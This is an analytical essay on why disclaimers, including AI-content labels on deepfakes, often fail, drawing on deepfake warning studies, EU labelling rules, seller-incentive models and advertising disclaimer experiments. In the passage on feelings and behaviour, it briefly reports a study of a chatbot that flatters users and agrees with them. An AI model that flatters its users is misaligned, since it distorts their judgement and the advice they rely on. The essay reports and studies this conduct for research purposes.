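# When disclaimers fail because a product's appeal depends on the deception they disclaim

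## Disclaimers, and products that sell by resemblance

Most product labels tell buyers something they could not learn by looking. A sticker on a ladder gives the heaviest load it will bear. Nothing about the ladder's appearance contradicts the sticker, and a buyer who reads it usually wants the ladder as much as before. A warning on a fake video, however, contradicts what the viewer sees. Suppose a clip seems to show a local official admitting, on a hidden camera in a bar, that he took a bribe. If viewers are warned beforehand that the clip is a fake made with AI, they have to disregard the confession they see. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made such a clip, and about half of the people who watched it after a warning still relied on the confession when they judged the official's guilt.

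A fabricated confession is not evidence of guilt or innocence, so a viewer who accepts the warning completely should believe whatever they would have believed about the official without seeing the clip. Clark and Lewandowsky allowed for this by marking the middle of their guilt scale "impossible to say". A buyer reading a ladder sticker only has to add one fact to others, whereas the viewer has to keep a vivid scene from influencing a judgement to which it seems highly relevant.

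### The terms

A disclaimer is a statement attached to a product or message that denies or limits something its appearance suggests. Examples include "results not typical" under a slimmer's before-and-after photographs and "parody" in the name of an account that imitates a politician. A warning sticker on a ladder is not a disclaimer, because it doesn't deny or limit anything the ladder's appearance suggests. Whether a label is a disclaimer also depends on what it is attached to. "Made with AI" is background information under an abstract wallpaper pattern, but under what looks like a photograph of a flooded city it is a disclaimer, because it denies most of what the picture seems to prove. A product sells by resemblance when much of its appeal comes from looking, sounding or behaving like something it is not, as the flood picture does. Products here include free clips.

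A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles real people or events and could pass as authentic. European Union law defines the term more broadly. Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act, the content must resemble an "existing" person, object, place, entity or event, and must falsely appear authentic or truthful to somebody. The Commission reads "existing" loosely. It includes an invented person who could plausibly exist and an AI-made advertising picture that makes a product look better than the real thing, but not a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower.

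The Commission calls content authentic if its source, or the way it was made, is what it seems to be, and truthful if what it conveys is correct. If the official in the bar had taken a bribe, the fake clip of his confession would still be inauthentic, but its message would be true.

An AI label is a visible notice that someone made or altered the content with AI. A watermark is a visible or machine-readable mark that a system adds to content when generating it, so that others can trace its origin. Because people cannot perceive most machine-readable marks, the Commission does not accept them as a substitute for a notice that people can see or hear. Such a mark changes what an audience thinks only if software detects it and displays a label, which often does not happen. When Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded files from ten AI tools to four large social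 media platforms, the platforms labelled 61% of the uploads.

Several places, including the EU, China and California, now legally require AI labels. The EU's rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. Lawmakers assume that people will notice these labels and act on them.

### Who has to be fooled

How much good a disclaimer can do depends on whose false belief, if anyone's, the product needs. Three cases cover most of the ground.

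In case A, the product works only if it fools its audience, as with a fabricated news clip posted for views or an advertisement made to look like an article. In March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a video spread online in which President Zelensky appeared to tell his people to surrender. Clark and Lewandowsky call it a near miss because its quality was too poor to fool many people. A label that viewers noticed and believed would make such a clip useless to its maker, who will therefore tend to leave the label off or put it where few people look. An effective label usually has to come from someone else, such as the platform or a fact-checker.

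In case B, the buyer knows the product is fake and wants other people to be fooled. When someone pays a tenth of the usual price for a counterfeit handbag, the seller can print "replica" on the receipt without losing customers, because the people the bag will deceive never see the receipt. The same goes for a person who orders a fake clip to pass it on. The buyer doesn't need the disclaimer, and decides whether anyone else sees it.

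Digital marks should work better than a receipt because they sit inside the file, but platforms can remove them. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own test posts, the platforms had removed most of the original marks, apart from some that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still detect. A clip downloaded from one platform and reposted on another can therefore lose much of the evidence of its origin. The EU's labelling duty has a similar gap. A publisher judging whether content would mislead has to consider the audience it can reasonably foresee, but the Commission does not expect it to consider people outside that audience who later receive the item from others.

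In case C the user knows the truth and responds anyway. Readers grieve for characters in novels. People weep at a psychic's stage show even though their tickets are marked "for entertainment only" (some of them believe in the psychic, and for them the show is case A). Users of companion chatbots, programs that converse like a friend or lover, can grow attached to something they know to be software. A disclaimer repeats what these users already know, and because their response never rested on a false belief, it gives them no reason to stop. Often nobody would want them to stop, and the EU's rules allow for that. For a deepfake in an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the Commission accepts a disclosure that does not interfere with the audience's enjoyment.

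Each case describes how an item relates to a particular viewer, so one item can fall under several cases. First Draft's *From deepfakes to TikTok filters*, an article on how to label AI content, describes a very realistic fake of Tom Cruise that its creator posted under the handle "deeptomcruise". Anyone who read the handle could enjoy the clip as an imitation, which is case C. Many of the people shocked by the clip had apparently missed the handle, so for them it was case A. Someone who reposted it under another name to trick friends would have made it case B.

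An experiment can also mix cases. Clark and Lewandowsky point out that few filmgoers would call a character innocent of his on-screen crimes merely because the film is fiction. The official in their experiment was also fictional, and they concede that some participants may have judged him within the story. Those participants would have been responding as in case C, although the experiment was meant to test case A.

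### Process labels and harm labels

The wording of a label also limits what it can correct. A process label describes how content was made, for example "AI-generated" or "digitally altered". A harm label warns that content may mislead, for example "false" or "could mislead people". In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues tested both kinds on 7,579 Americans, using misleading AI-made pictures that had already circulated online.

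Process labels and harm labels have different aims and different standards for success. A platform that uses process labels puts them on all AI-made pictures, including harmless ones. It succeeds if viewers understand where the pictures come from, and it may not want to discourage sharing. A platform that uses harm labels puts them on a smaller set of pictures, and it fails if people keep believing and sharing those pictures. David Rand, one of Wittenberg's co-authors, told MIT's Sloan School of Management that the two should be kept apart because a good deal of AI content misleads nobody and a good deal of misleading content involves no AI. People also interpret the labels' wording differently. In an earlier test by Rand and others, participants associated "deepfake" and "manipulated" most closely with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it.

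Viewers don't always separate whether content is AI-generated from whether it is true. Wittenberg and colleagues asked participants how far each label had helped them tell whether the content was true. On average, participants said every label had given at least some help, including the plain "AI-generated" one, which doesn't indicate whether content is true. Inferring from that label that the content is false happens to be right for pictures chosen because they mislead, but it would be wrong for a true story with an AI-made illustration. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a preprint on partial labelling, raises the concern that viewers may confuse the authenticity of a picture with the truth of the information beside it.

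The EU's rule combines the two approaches oddly. Its trigger is close to a harm test, since content counts as a deepfake only if it would falsely appear authentic or truthful to someone. But the notice it requires is a process label, disclosing that the content is artificially generated or manipulated. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) describes icons from a draft code of practice with the words "AI GENERATED" and "AI MODIFIED". A viewer who understands either icon still has to judge whether to believe the picture.

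### Four things a label can change

A label can affect an audience in four ways, and any of them can change without the others changing. For the clip of the bribed official, the four effects correspond to these questions.

| What may change | What one would ask a viewer |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Did you see a notice on the clip? |
| Belief about origin | Is the clip a deepfake? |
| Belief about content | Did the official take a bribe? |
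| Feeling or behaviour | Do you trust him less? Would you share the clip, or vote against him? |

Researchers tend to assume that people notice labels. Wittenberg and colleagues put a small banner under the picture, and some participants wrote afterwards that they had missed it at first. Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Synthetic Content*, compared ten label designs and dropped participants who failed a question about what the label contained. That is a sensible way to compare designs, but the results cover only people who had read the label, so they overstate how well labels work when someone is scrolling quickly.

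Disclaimers change beliefs about where something came from more readily than beliefs about what it shows. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, gave 1,250 people in the UK the story of a hit-and-run accident. Most of them also watched a deepfake in which a woman names a local politician as the driver, and some of these viewers were warned first. Participants then answered separate questions about whether the video was a deepfake and whether the politician was guilty. The warning accounted for about 27% of the variance in answers about fakeness and about 13% of the variance in judgements of guilt. Even the warned viewers thought him guiltier than people who had only read the story did.

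A label can also affect behaviour less than belief. In the first of Wittenberg's two experiments, the "AI-generated" label lowered belief in a picture's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a small but detectable effect, while people's stated willingness to share the post changed by 0.04, too little to tell from zero. Wittenberg and colleagues had expected that the two effects might differ, because people share things for reasons other than accuracy, such as amusement. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), labelling a text about a policy made readers think it less accurate and lowered their interest in the policy, but did not significantly change their support for it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages were about equally persuasive whether the label named an expert AI model or a human policy expert,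 or there was no label.

Feelings about a person may be even harder to reverse. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports an experiment in which fake clips reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected they were fake. The pattern extends to chatbots. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a 2,610-person test of a chatbot that flatters its users and agrees with them. Explicit warnings about the flattery slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot but did little to reduce the influence of its advice. A notice saying only that it was an AI made no detectable difference to how people saw it, as one would expect if they already knew.

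The four outcomes can differ, so a result about one is poor evidence about another, and the literature often conflates them. Gamage and colleagues called one of their variables "Belief-Of-Content", but it measured whether participants thought AI had created or significantly altered the image, which is belief about origin. They also labelled all eight test images, four of which were genuine, so the higher scores in the labelled groups show that people believed the labels, not that they had become better at telling fakes from photographs. Rijsbosch and colleagues nonetheless cite the study, along with three others, for the claim that AI labels can inform users and help counter misinformation. It supports the point about informing users, but it has little bearing on misinformation because Gamage and colleagues never asked whether anyone believed a false claim.

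Clark and Lewandowsky found similar gaps in earlier work on deepfake warnings. Some experimenters had not measured the influence of the video at all. Others had asked participants whether it seemed credible, but not what happened in it.

The "engagement behaviors" in Gamage's study are ratings, from one to five, of how likely a person would be to like, comment on or share a post, rather than observed actions. Wittenberg's sharing figures are stated intentions too. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) objects more generally that nearly all such measures are reports people give after they have taken in the item, so a researcher cannot tell whether a label changed what people saw or what they were willing to say about it.

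## Why a disclaimer might fail: the arguments and a simple model

Some viewers never see the label on a fake clip. Others read it and believe it, but still hold the clip against the person it shows. Researchers in warning design, advertising law, psychology and economics have offered different reasons for these failures, and the reasons call for different remedies. A bigger label would help viewers who missed a small one, but not those who believed the label and were swayed anyway.

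### Four steps from a label to a judgement

A label on the clip of the bribed official has to get through four steps with each viewer. The viewer has to notice it. They have to understand it, and not take "AI modified" to mean that someone brightened the colours. They have to believe it, which they may refuse to do if they think the platform labels whatever it dislikes. Then they have to apply it, by leaving the confession out when they judge the official. The share of viewers who do all this is

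s = n × u × b × d

where n is the share of all viewers who notice the label, u is the share of noticers who understand it, b is the share of those who understand it and also believe it, and d is the share of believers who discount the clip accordingly.

Suppose that 1,000 people watch the clip, and take the invented values n = 0.7, u = 0.9, b = 0.8 and d = 0.5. Then 700 people notice the label, 630 understand it, 504 believe it and 252 apply it, so s is about 0.25. If the platform made the label impossible to miss, n would rise to 1, but s would rise only to 0.36. Even if everybody noticed, understood and believed the label, s would be only 0.5, because half of them still wouldn't use what they knew. Raising d from 0.5 to 0.8, with n still at 0.7, would increase s to 0.40, which is more than the 0.36 gained by making the label impossible to miss.

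The 0.5 is invented but consistent with Clark and Lewandowsky's result, though some of their viewers may have doubted the warning, which would be a failure of b.

Researchers on safety warnings have long used similar models. In *Preface to the Special Issue* (2010), Mayhorn and Wogalter described one that follows a warning from its source to a receiver. The receiver must notice the warning, keep paying attention to it, understand it, believe it and be motivated to act on it before their behaviour can change. Failure at any stage prevents the later ones. Taha (2019), in *Exploiting Pre-Existing Beliefs*, an article on US advertising law, argues that a disclaimer must be "seen, read, understood, and believed". His list has no counterpart to d, the step that sets the ceiling in the example.

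The formula is true by definition, but forecasts made with it are doubtful because they assume that changing one share leaves the others unchanged. A larger label may reach people who were barely paying attention and who care little about the official, which would lower d. The larger label may also look more official, which would raise b.

A more serious objection is that labels have effects the formula leaves out. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports that labelled faces drew a larger early brain response than unlabelled ones from its 30 participants, whether or not the label was right. Labels also led people to look at the faces in more, shorter glances. Some people also apply a label to the wrong thing. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI-made pictures reduced belief in the false claims beside them, as intended,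 but also made people more sceptical of true claims with labelled pictures. The same participants became more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures. A high s can therefore come with new mistakes that the formula doesn't subtract.

### What a seller implies by mentioning a feature

In a 2019 Super Bowl advertisement, a barrel of corn syrup arrives by mistake at the castle where Bud Light is brewed. The king and his party haul it to the castles of two rival beers, which do use corn syrup. Everything the advertisement claimed was true. But beer brewed without corn syrup is no healthier, and the brewer's own focus groups had found that consumers generally don't distinguish corn syrup from high-fructose corn syrup, a sweetener many of them avoid. The brewer suggested that drinkers might prefer Bud Light's ingredients for other reasons, such as a liking for "farm-to-table"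 food, but a court thought the evidence weighed against that explanation.

Taha uses the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation to explain why a true statement can mislead like this. Grice proposed that listeners assume speakers are cooperating with them, and use that assumption to work out what a remark implies. One of his maxims is "Be relevant." If a hungry man asks a shopkeeper about restaurants and she mentions one ten minutes away without saying whether it is open, he takes her to mean that it is, because a closed restaurant would be no use to him.

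Taha argues that people assume relevance even more strongly in advertising, because ads cost money. He cites a price of about $342,000 for thirty seconds of national television. Viewers find it hard to believe that a company would pay that much to mention something that makes no difference, so highlighting a feature implies that it makes the product better.

The implication misleads even people who had no mistaken belief to begin with. In the 1990s, the maker of Tums advertised the antacid as "aluminum-free" when many people had heard a false rumour that aluminium in such products could cause Alzheimer's disease. The advertisements never mentioned the disease. Taha points out that a shopper who had never heard the rumour would still conclude that aluminium must be bad for something, and might guess that it made antacids work less well. A disclaimer about Alzheimer's would not correct that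 guess.

A disclaimer in such an advertisement contradicts what the rest of the advertisement implies, so the audience has to work out why a company would pay to mention a feature and then say it doesn't matter. Taha argues that if a disclaimer persuaded people to disregard the feature, companies would stop paying to highlight it. He concludes that regulators should simply ban the highlighting where the feature matters only to people who hold the false belief, and he is skeptical of the disclaimers that US agencies have required for mutual funds and cigarettes. His reasoning also suggests that an advertiser who keeps highlighting the feature next to the disclaimer probably expects the disclaimer to fail.

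Taha's reasoning about beer and antacids also applies to fakes. Someone who posts what looks like a photograph of a flooded city, with the city's name above it, implies that the city has flooded, because there would otherwise be little reason to post it. A viewer who reads "AI-generated" underneath still has to explain why the picture is there, and one natural explanation is that it illustrates a real flood.

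The best objection comes from Grice himself, who held that a speaker can cancel an implication by adding that they don't mean it. If the shopkeeper says "There's a good restaurant ten minutes away, but it may be shut today", the man understands her. Likewise, "aluminium-free, though aluminium in antacids is harmless" should work as a disclaimer.

But the shopkeeper's remark still has a point after she qualifies it, because the man can telephone the restaurant or go tomorrow. The antacid maker's remark has lost its point, so the shopper looks for another one and may settle on the implication that the company has just denied. If that is right, disclaimers should work best when they leave the audience some other reason for the message. The label "parody" gives viewers a reason for a clip to exist, but "AI-generated" usually doesn't. The shopkeeper also qualifies her remark in the same voice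 and at the same volume, which few advertisers do.

### Knowing and reacting

Three ideas from psychology and philosophy suggest why the clip might influence even a viewer who notices the label, understands it and has no doubts about it.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued in 1991, as Spinoza had, that understanding a statement involves representing it as true, and that rejecting it is a separate, later step. Descartes had held that people first understand a claim and then accept or deny it. Gilbert and others had tested the idea in 1990 by teaching people new claims, telling them that some were false, and sometimes interrupting them with a second task. If belief comes first, the interrupted people should tend to treat the false claims as true, and they did. The philosopher Mandelbaum (2014) defends a strong version, on which we generally believe what people tell us even when we know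 it is false. On any version, a distracted person scrolling through a feed is in much the same position as Gilbert's interrupted participants.

Two later papers weaken this evidence. Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Plausibility matters*, repeated one of the 1990 experiments and varied how plausible the claims were. Participants did not tend to treat implausible claims as true, and seemed to take them as false from the start. This suggests that people can dismiss outlandish fakes without a label, but it doesn't help much with good deepfakes, which are plausible by design. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, object that participants in such experiments could only answer "true" or "false", so undecided people had to pick one and researchers may have recorded guesses as beliefs. This objection weakens the theory more because it also applies to plausible claims.

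The continued influence effect is the tendency of information to keep shaping people's judgement after they learn that it is false. *Experiencing misinformation* (Kuhn, Ortega and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical experiment, which Ecker and others published in 2010. Participants read about a minibus accident whose victims were at first said to be elderly, and later read a correction. Beforehand, some received a warning that news reports aren't always checked, and others received a detailed explanation of the continued influence effect. The explanation reduced the effect more than the vaguer warning did, but neither removed it.

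Kuhn and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that after a correction, readers keep using the false detail to make sense of events unless someone gives them another account, preferably of what caused what. Viewers of the bribe clip would have such an account if they learned that a rival's campaign had made it to win an election, but the label "AI-generated" doesn't provide one. The second is that people remember the content and forget where it came from, so months later a voter may recall something about the official and a bribe. A warning beforehand should help with this, because people can mark the information as suspect while they take it in.

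The gap can't be the whole explanation, because Clark and Lewandowsky's viewers were warned before they saw anything and had no earlier story to replace. A simpler explanation for why people hold on to corrected information is that they don't entirely trust the correction. A viewer who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the label is wrong has reason to give the confession some weight. To separate this from true continued influence, experimenters have to ask each participant how sure they are that the clip is fake.

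A third idea comes from the philosopher Tamar Gendler. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) begins with the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway some 4,000 feet up. Visitors wouldn't step onto it if they doubted it would hold, yet some cling to the side. Gendler also describes experiments by Paul Rozin in which people hesitated to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces, although they knew exactly what it was. She calls the state behind such reactions an alief. What a person sees sets off linked images, feelings and impulses, whatever the person believes. On the Skywalk, these are roughly "very high up, not safe, get off".

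Gendler rejects other explanations. The fudge-eaters aren't pretending or deceiving themselves, because they readily agree that the fudge is fudge. Nor have they forgotten it or begun to doubt it. Gendler sets her own watch five minutes fast, and it makes her hurry even when she remembers that it is wrong. If some responses to a deepfake are aliefs, a label can't remove them by informing the viewer, because they didn't come from what the viewer knew.

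Not everyone accepts that alief is a distinct state of mind. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires fully explain many of Gendler's cases. One might say that the visitor who grips the rail believes the floor is safe and wants the dizziness to stop. *Alief or belief?* takes a middle position, that alief is real but explains less than Gendler thinks. For disclaimers, the size of the effect matters more than its name, and Gendler's own account gives reason not to overestimate it. She says her subjects would bet on what they believe, and the Skywalk visitors do walk out. Alief may explain why someone flinches or feels distaste for a politician without explaining how they vote.

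Brain recordings suggest that believing a face is AI-made sometimes weakens people's emotional response to it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an earlier experiment by Eiserbeck and others, who showed people real photographs and told them that some were AI-made. When people thought a smile was fake, most of their usual early emotional response to it disappeared, but their response to angry faces was the same either way. In the newer experiment, labels made no difference to the measure of emotional engagement. If the difference between smiles and angry faces holds up, a label might weaken the appeal of a fake endorsement more easily than the emotional force of a fake accusation. But these are responses to still photographs of faces, which are very different from a judgement about bribery.

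### What a label costs the seller

The arguments so far depend on someone adding a label, and in case A that person loses by doing so. A simple model of the loss divides a product's appeal into two parts: R, the part that remains when the audience knows the truth, and B, the part that depends on the audience believing something false. (B here is a quantity, not case B.) A label that corrects a share s of the audience loses the seller B × s of the product's appeal.

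The table applies this to two invented products, each with a total appeal of 100. It uses s = 0.36, the value for a label that nobody can miss.

| | Parody | Fake news clip |
|---|---|---|
| R, appeal that survives knowing | 90 | 10 |
| B, appeal that needs belief | 10 | 90 |
| Cost of a label when s = 0.36 | 3.6 | 32.4 |
| Cost of a label that works on everyone (s = 1) | 10 | 90 |

The maker of the parody loses very little by labelling it and might do it out of courtesy, but a label would reduce the fake news clip's appeal by about a third. The model therefore predicts that people will most often hide or omit labels where the labels would matter most.

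The cost to the seller rises with s, so every improvement to a label also gives the maker of a deceptive product more reason to leave it off. A label that has no effect costs the seller nothing to display. This is close to Taha's point about advertisers.

Some evidence suggests that a large part of a product's appeal can depend on belief. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, cite a 2019 experiment by Luo and others in which customers responded to a sales chatbot much as they did to human salespeople, but purchases fell significantly once customers learned it was a chatbot. The chatbot's pitch hadn't changed, so the difference was B. The evidence on ordinary posts is mixed. Rijsbosch and colleagues mention studies in which people engaged less with content labelled as AI-made, which could discourage creators from disclosing it, while *Unspectacular Feed* mentions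 another in which labels made no significant difference to self-reported engagement.

Wu and colleagues also develop a fuller model, in which a creator on a platform can make something by hand, make it with AI and label it, or make it with AI and not label it. A labelled item keeps a fraction f of its value, and f varies because some audiences mind AI more than others. If the platform catches a creator who didn't label an AI item, the audience discounts the item for the concealment as well as for the AI use, and the platform imposes a penalty, p.

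In the illustrations that Wu and colleagues give, the platform's detector is right 60% of the time, and concealment costs a further fifth of the item's value when it comes to light. Suppose that AI-made work is as good as handmade work, and that both are worth 1. A creator who labels an item then gets f. A creator who keeps quiet gets, on average,

0.4 + 0.6 × (0.8f − p)

before costs and the platform's commission, which are the same in both cases. With no penalty, keeping quiet pays better than labelling whenever f is below about 0.77. If AI also halves the cost of production, and the other figures are as in the paper's illustrations, creators with f below about 0.51 do best to work by hand. So creators with tolerant audiences label their work, a middle group conceals, and those with the most sensitive audiences avoid AI. The two invented products fall where one would expect. The parody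 keeps 96% of its appeal after labelling, so its maker labels it. The fake news clip keeps 68%, and its maker keeps quiet.

The main objection to the gloomy prediction comes from the same model. With these figures, a penalty of 0.11, about a ninth of the value of a handmade item, is enough to leave no creator better off keeping quiet. Concealment depends on weak enforcement, so the incentives don't make it inevitable.

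Such a small penalty is enough partly because creators with sensitive audiences can go back to working by hand. A person who fakes a confession can't, since there is no real confession to film. The penalty needed to make labelling the better choice for that person depends on how well the label works. When s is 0.36, a penalty of 0.08 is enough. If the label worked on everyone, the clip would keep only a tenth of its appeal, and the penalty would have to reach 0.58. Better labels therefore need much stricter enforcement. Penalties also have little effect on someone who posts from a new account.

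In the model, the platform earns a commission on whatever people watch, and it chooses the penalty that brings in the most money. Wu and colleagues find that as AI-made work gets better, the platform's best policy shifts from a penalty that deters all concealment to a milder one, and eventually to none. A regulator with no share in the revenue would not have this reason to weaken enforcement.

### When nobody is fooled

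On a rival view, much of this worry is misplaced, because people who enjoy a resemblance usually know that it is one, as in case C. Gendler borrows an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, in which a man called Charles watches a horror film about a green slime. When the slime seems to come at the audience, he shrieks and clutches his chair. Charles bought his ticket to be frightened by something he knows isn't real.

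On this view, a strong response to a labelled fake is not evidence that the label failed. Charles stays in his seat instead of running for the exit because he is applying his knowledge that the film is fiction. If we measured d by his fear, it would look like zero, even though he has made no mistake for a label to correct.

Grice's maxim isn't a problem either, because the film has an obvious purpose other than informing anyone about slime. Nobody has a reason to hide the label, since B is zero and nobody loses anything by showing it. Sometimes the label is part of what people are paying for. Skywalk visitors pay for a feeling of danger, and can buy a souvenir photograph with the words "I did it!!!", but few of them would step onto the glass if they weren't sure it was safe, so a sign about the strength of the floor makes the thrill possible.

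Some people who appear to be fooled may not be. Levy's *Believing in Shmeliefs* discusses some philosophers' view that people who claim to believe outlandish things, such as that the Earth is flat, have mistaken their imaginings for beliefs. Levy doubts this, but he thinks some of these people are insincere. If either account is right, a survey that asks people whether they believe a fake will count some people as believers when they aren't.

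The rival view is right about novels, horror films and a good deal of parody. It also shows that people's continued response after a disclaimer does not necessarily mean the disclaimer failed. We also need to know whether the response rests on a false belief and whether the person would stand by it. Charles would stand by his and buy another ticket, whereas a juror who found that a fabricated confession had influenced their verdict would want to be rid of that influence.

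It is weaker where the fake shows a real person. Unlike Charles's slime, a politician has a reputation to lose, and Petrova's experiment suggests that viewers' suspicion of a clip doesn't protect it. R measures how much of a product's value to its seller remains once the audience knows the truth, but not the product's continuing effect on the person it depicts. A cruel parody may have an R of 90, carry an honest label with almost no loss to its maker, and still leave people thinking less of its target.

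## Experiments on disclaimers in advertising

Researchers have run experiments on disclaimers in advertising since the 1970s. Most of the advertisements they tested belong to case A, because the product sells when the audience believes something false. The advertiser highlights a fund's excellent record or a dieter who lost 60 pounds, and a nearby disclaimer contradicts part of what this implies. Researchers show the advertisement to some people with the disclaimer and to others without it, and compare what the two groups believe.

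### Past returns and company forecasts

A mutual fund pools money from many investors to buy shares or other assets. Fund companies mostly advertise the funds that have recently done best, but high returns usually come from luck, and funds that have beaten their rivals generally don't keep doing so. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires these advertisements to warn that past performance does not guarantee future results and that investors may lose money.

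Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings*, tested the SEC's warning. They adapted a real advertisement from *Money* magazine to an invented fund that had outperformed its peers. Each participant read one version and then said what returns they expected and how likely they were to invest. One version had no warning, one had the SEC's, and others had a more prominent or differently worded warning. People who read the SEC's warning expected the same returns as people who read none, and were just as willing to invest.

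A blunter warning worked better, lowering expected returns and willingness to invest by 12 to 23%, depending on the measure. It began "Do not expect the fund's quoted past performance to continue in the future", and explained that funds that have outperformed their peers generally don't keep doing so and that strong results are often due to chance. On some measures participants seemed to ignore the advertised returns completely, but on others the returns still influenced them somewhat.

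Taha thinks the official wording may even encourage the mistake, because saying that past returns don't "guarantee" future ones suggests that they are a good guide. If a friend says she can't guarantee that a restaurant will be open, we usually assume she thinks it will be.

Investors can also know that an advertisement is selective and fail to take that into account. Taha, in *Selling the Outlier* (2015), describes an experiment by Koehler and Mercer with an advertisement for two successful funds run by Fidelity, a large fund company. All but one participant agreed that Fidelity probably picks better-than-average funds to advertise. Even so, those who saw only the advertisement were more optimistic about a new Fidelity fund than those who were also reminded that Fidelity ran 30 funds of the same type.

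In a similar experiment with an invented company, the words "2 of 30 funds" seemed to make people discount the advertised returns entirely. Participants who didn't see this reminder did not think the company ran fewer funds, so it apparently worked by prompting people to apply what they already knew, which is the last of the four steps from a label to a judgement. But the participants were business students and expert investors, and the reminder made no significant difference to the half who were weaker at statistical reasoning, so it would probably help the general public less.

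Warnings on company forecasts can fail at the same step. In *Disclaiming the Future*, Asay and Hales recruited 241 people online and told them about a fictional drinks company. Participants valued its shares from 0 to 100 before and after reading a press release that reported disappointing earnings. Hopeful forecasts in the release raised valuations markedly. Half of the releases also contained a 120-word warning against placing "undue reliance" on the forecasts.

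Participants who read the warning rated the release as less reliable than the others did, at 4.86 on a seven-point scale against 5.36. They had evidently noticed the warning, understood it and believed it to some degree. But both groups changed their valuations of the company by about the same amount.

In a second experiment, Asay and Hales asked 200 people to imagine that they had bought more shares because of the press release and then lost money. When participants learned that the managers had probably known the forecasts were false, they felt less entitled to compensation if the release had included the warning (3.86 against 4.35 on a seven-point scale). A warning like this would benefit the seller, because it does not affect buyers' judgement but makes them feel less aggrieved afterwards. The losses were imagined, however, and people who had lost their own savings might be less forgiving.

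### Testimonials from unusually successful customers

An advertisement for a diet programme may quote a customer who lost 30 pounds when most customers lost very little. The customer may be telling the truth, but readers tend to assume the result is typical. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, commissioned two studies of this problem from Hastak and Mazis, and Taha relies heavily on them in *Selling the Outlier*.

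In the study from 2004, participants read a weight-loss advertisement in which customers said they had lost between 24 and 36 pounds. The advertisement made no claim about what anyone else would lose, but 67% of participants thought that new users could expect to lose at least 20 pounds on average. When customers said they had lost between 48 and 72 pounds, 39% expected an average loss of at least 40 pounds.

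Hastak and Mazis then added disclaimers to advertisements for the diet programme, a dietary supplement and a business opportunity. One read "Results not typical". Another stated that the testimonials came from a few people and that "you are not likely to have similar results". Between 22.6% and 50.8% of readers, depending on the version, still believed that at least half of new users would do about as well as the people in the advertisement.

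The earlier study, from 2003, used a letter promoting a supplement. Only 12% of readers thought the supplement would relieve pain for at least half of the people who took it when the letter had no testimonials, compared with 79% when it did. Hastak and Mazis then tested strongly worded, prominent disclaimers on the letter, and between 44.1% and 70.5% of readers still believed the supplement would help at least half of its users. The disclaimers probably reduced the false belief, but it remained far more common than it was without testimonials.

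Some versions of the diet advertisement in the 2004 study instead disclosed that the average user lost about 10 pounds in three months. Among people who read the smaller testimonials, this cut the share who expected an average loss of at least 20 pounds from 67% to 46%. Among those who read the larger testimonials, it cut the share who expected at least 40 pounds from 39% to 10%, but 42% still expected at least 20 pounds, twice the disclosed average.

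Some readers may not have read the disclaimer, or may have doubted it. Taha's explanation is anchoring, in which a number pulls people's estimates towards it even when they know they should ignore it. For example, a loss of 20 pounds sounds modest next to a customer's loss of 60.

Taha considers a more exact disclosure, such as "only 2% of users lose 30 pounds or more", but knows of no test of it and doubts it would work. He cites a study of three groups of highly educated adults in which only 15 to 21% of each group got three simple questions about chances and percentages all right. He suggests that the only real counterweight might be an equally vivid testimonial from a customer who gained 10 pounds.

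He concludes that regulators should seriously consider banning atypical testimonials. The evidence for a ban is stronger when the disclaimer is "results not typical" than when it gives the average result, since a plain statement of the average cut a false belief from 39% to 10%. But Hastak and Mazis asked people to read the advertisement and then questioned them about it. Someone who comes across it in a magazine may never reach the disclosure, so the benefit is probably smaller outside the laboratory.

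### Cigarettes without additives

Tobacco companies used to advertise some cigarettes as free of additives. Such cigarettes are no safer than others, but many smokers believe they are less harmful. Around 2000 the FTC reached settlements with three companies that required their advertisements to include the blunt disclaimer "No additives in our tobacco does NOT mean a safer cigarette."

Six of the seven R.J. Reynolds advertisements in the FTC's complaint gave taste as the reason for leaving out additives. The FTC still alleged that they implied a health benefit, consistent with its practice of judging an advertisement by its net impression, the overall message an ordinary person takes from it. On Grice's account of conversation, an advertisement about taste should be easier to correct than one for an "aluminum-free" antacid, because taste is still a reason to mention "no additives" after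 the company has denied the health benefit.

Nearly two decades later, according to Taha, many smokers still believed that additive-free cigarettes were safer. He cites an experiment by Pearson and others in which the words "100% Additive-Free" on a pack of Natural American Spirit, a leading "natural" brand, made the cigarettes seem less risky to smoke. *Attitudinal Spillover from Misleading Natural Cigarette Marketing* (2019) also cites studies in which the brand's advertising sustained this mistaken belief.

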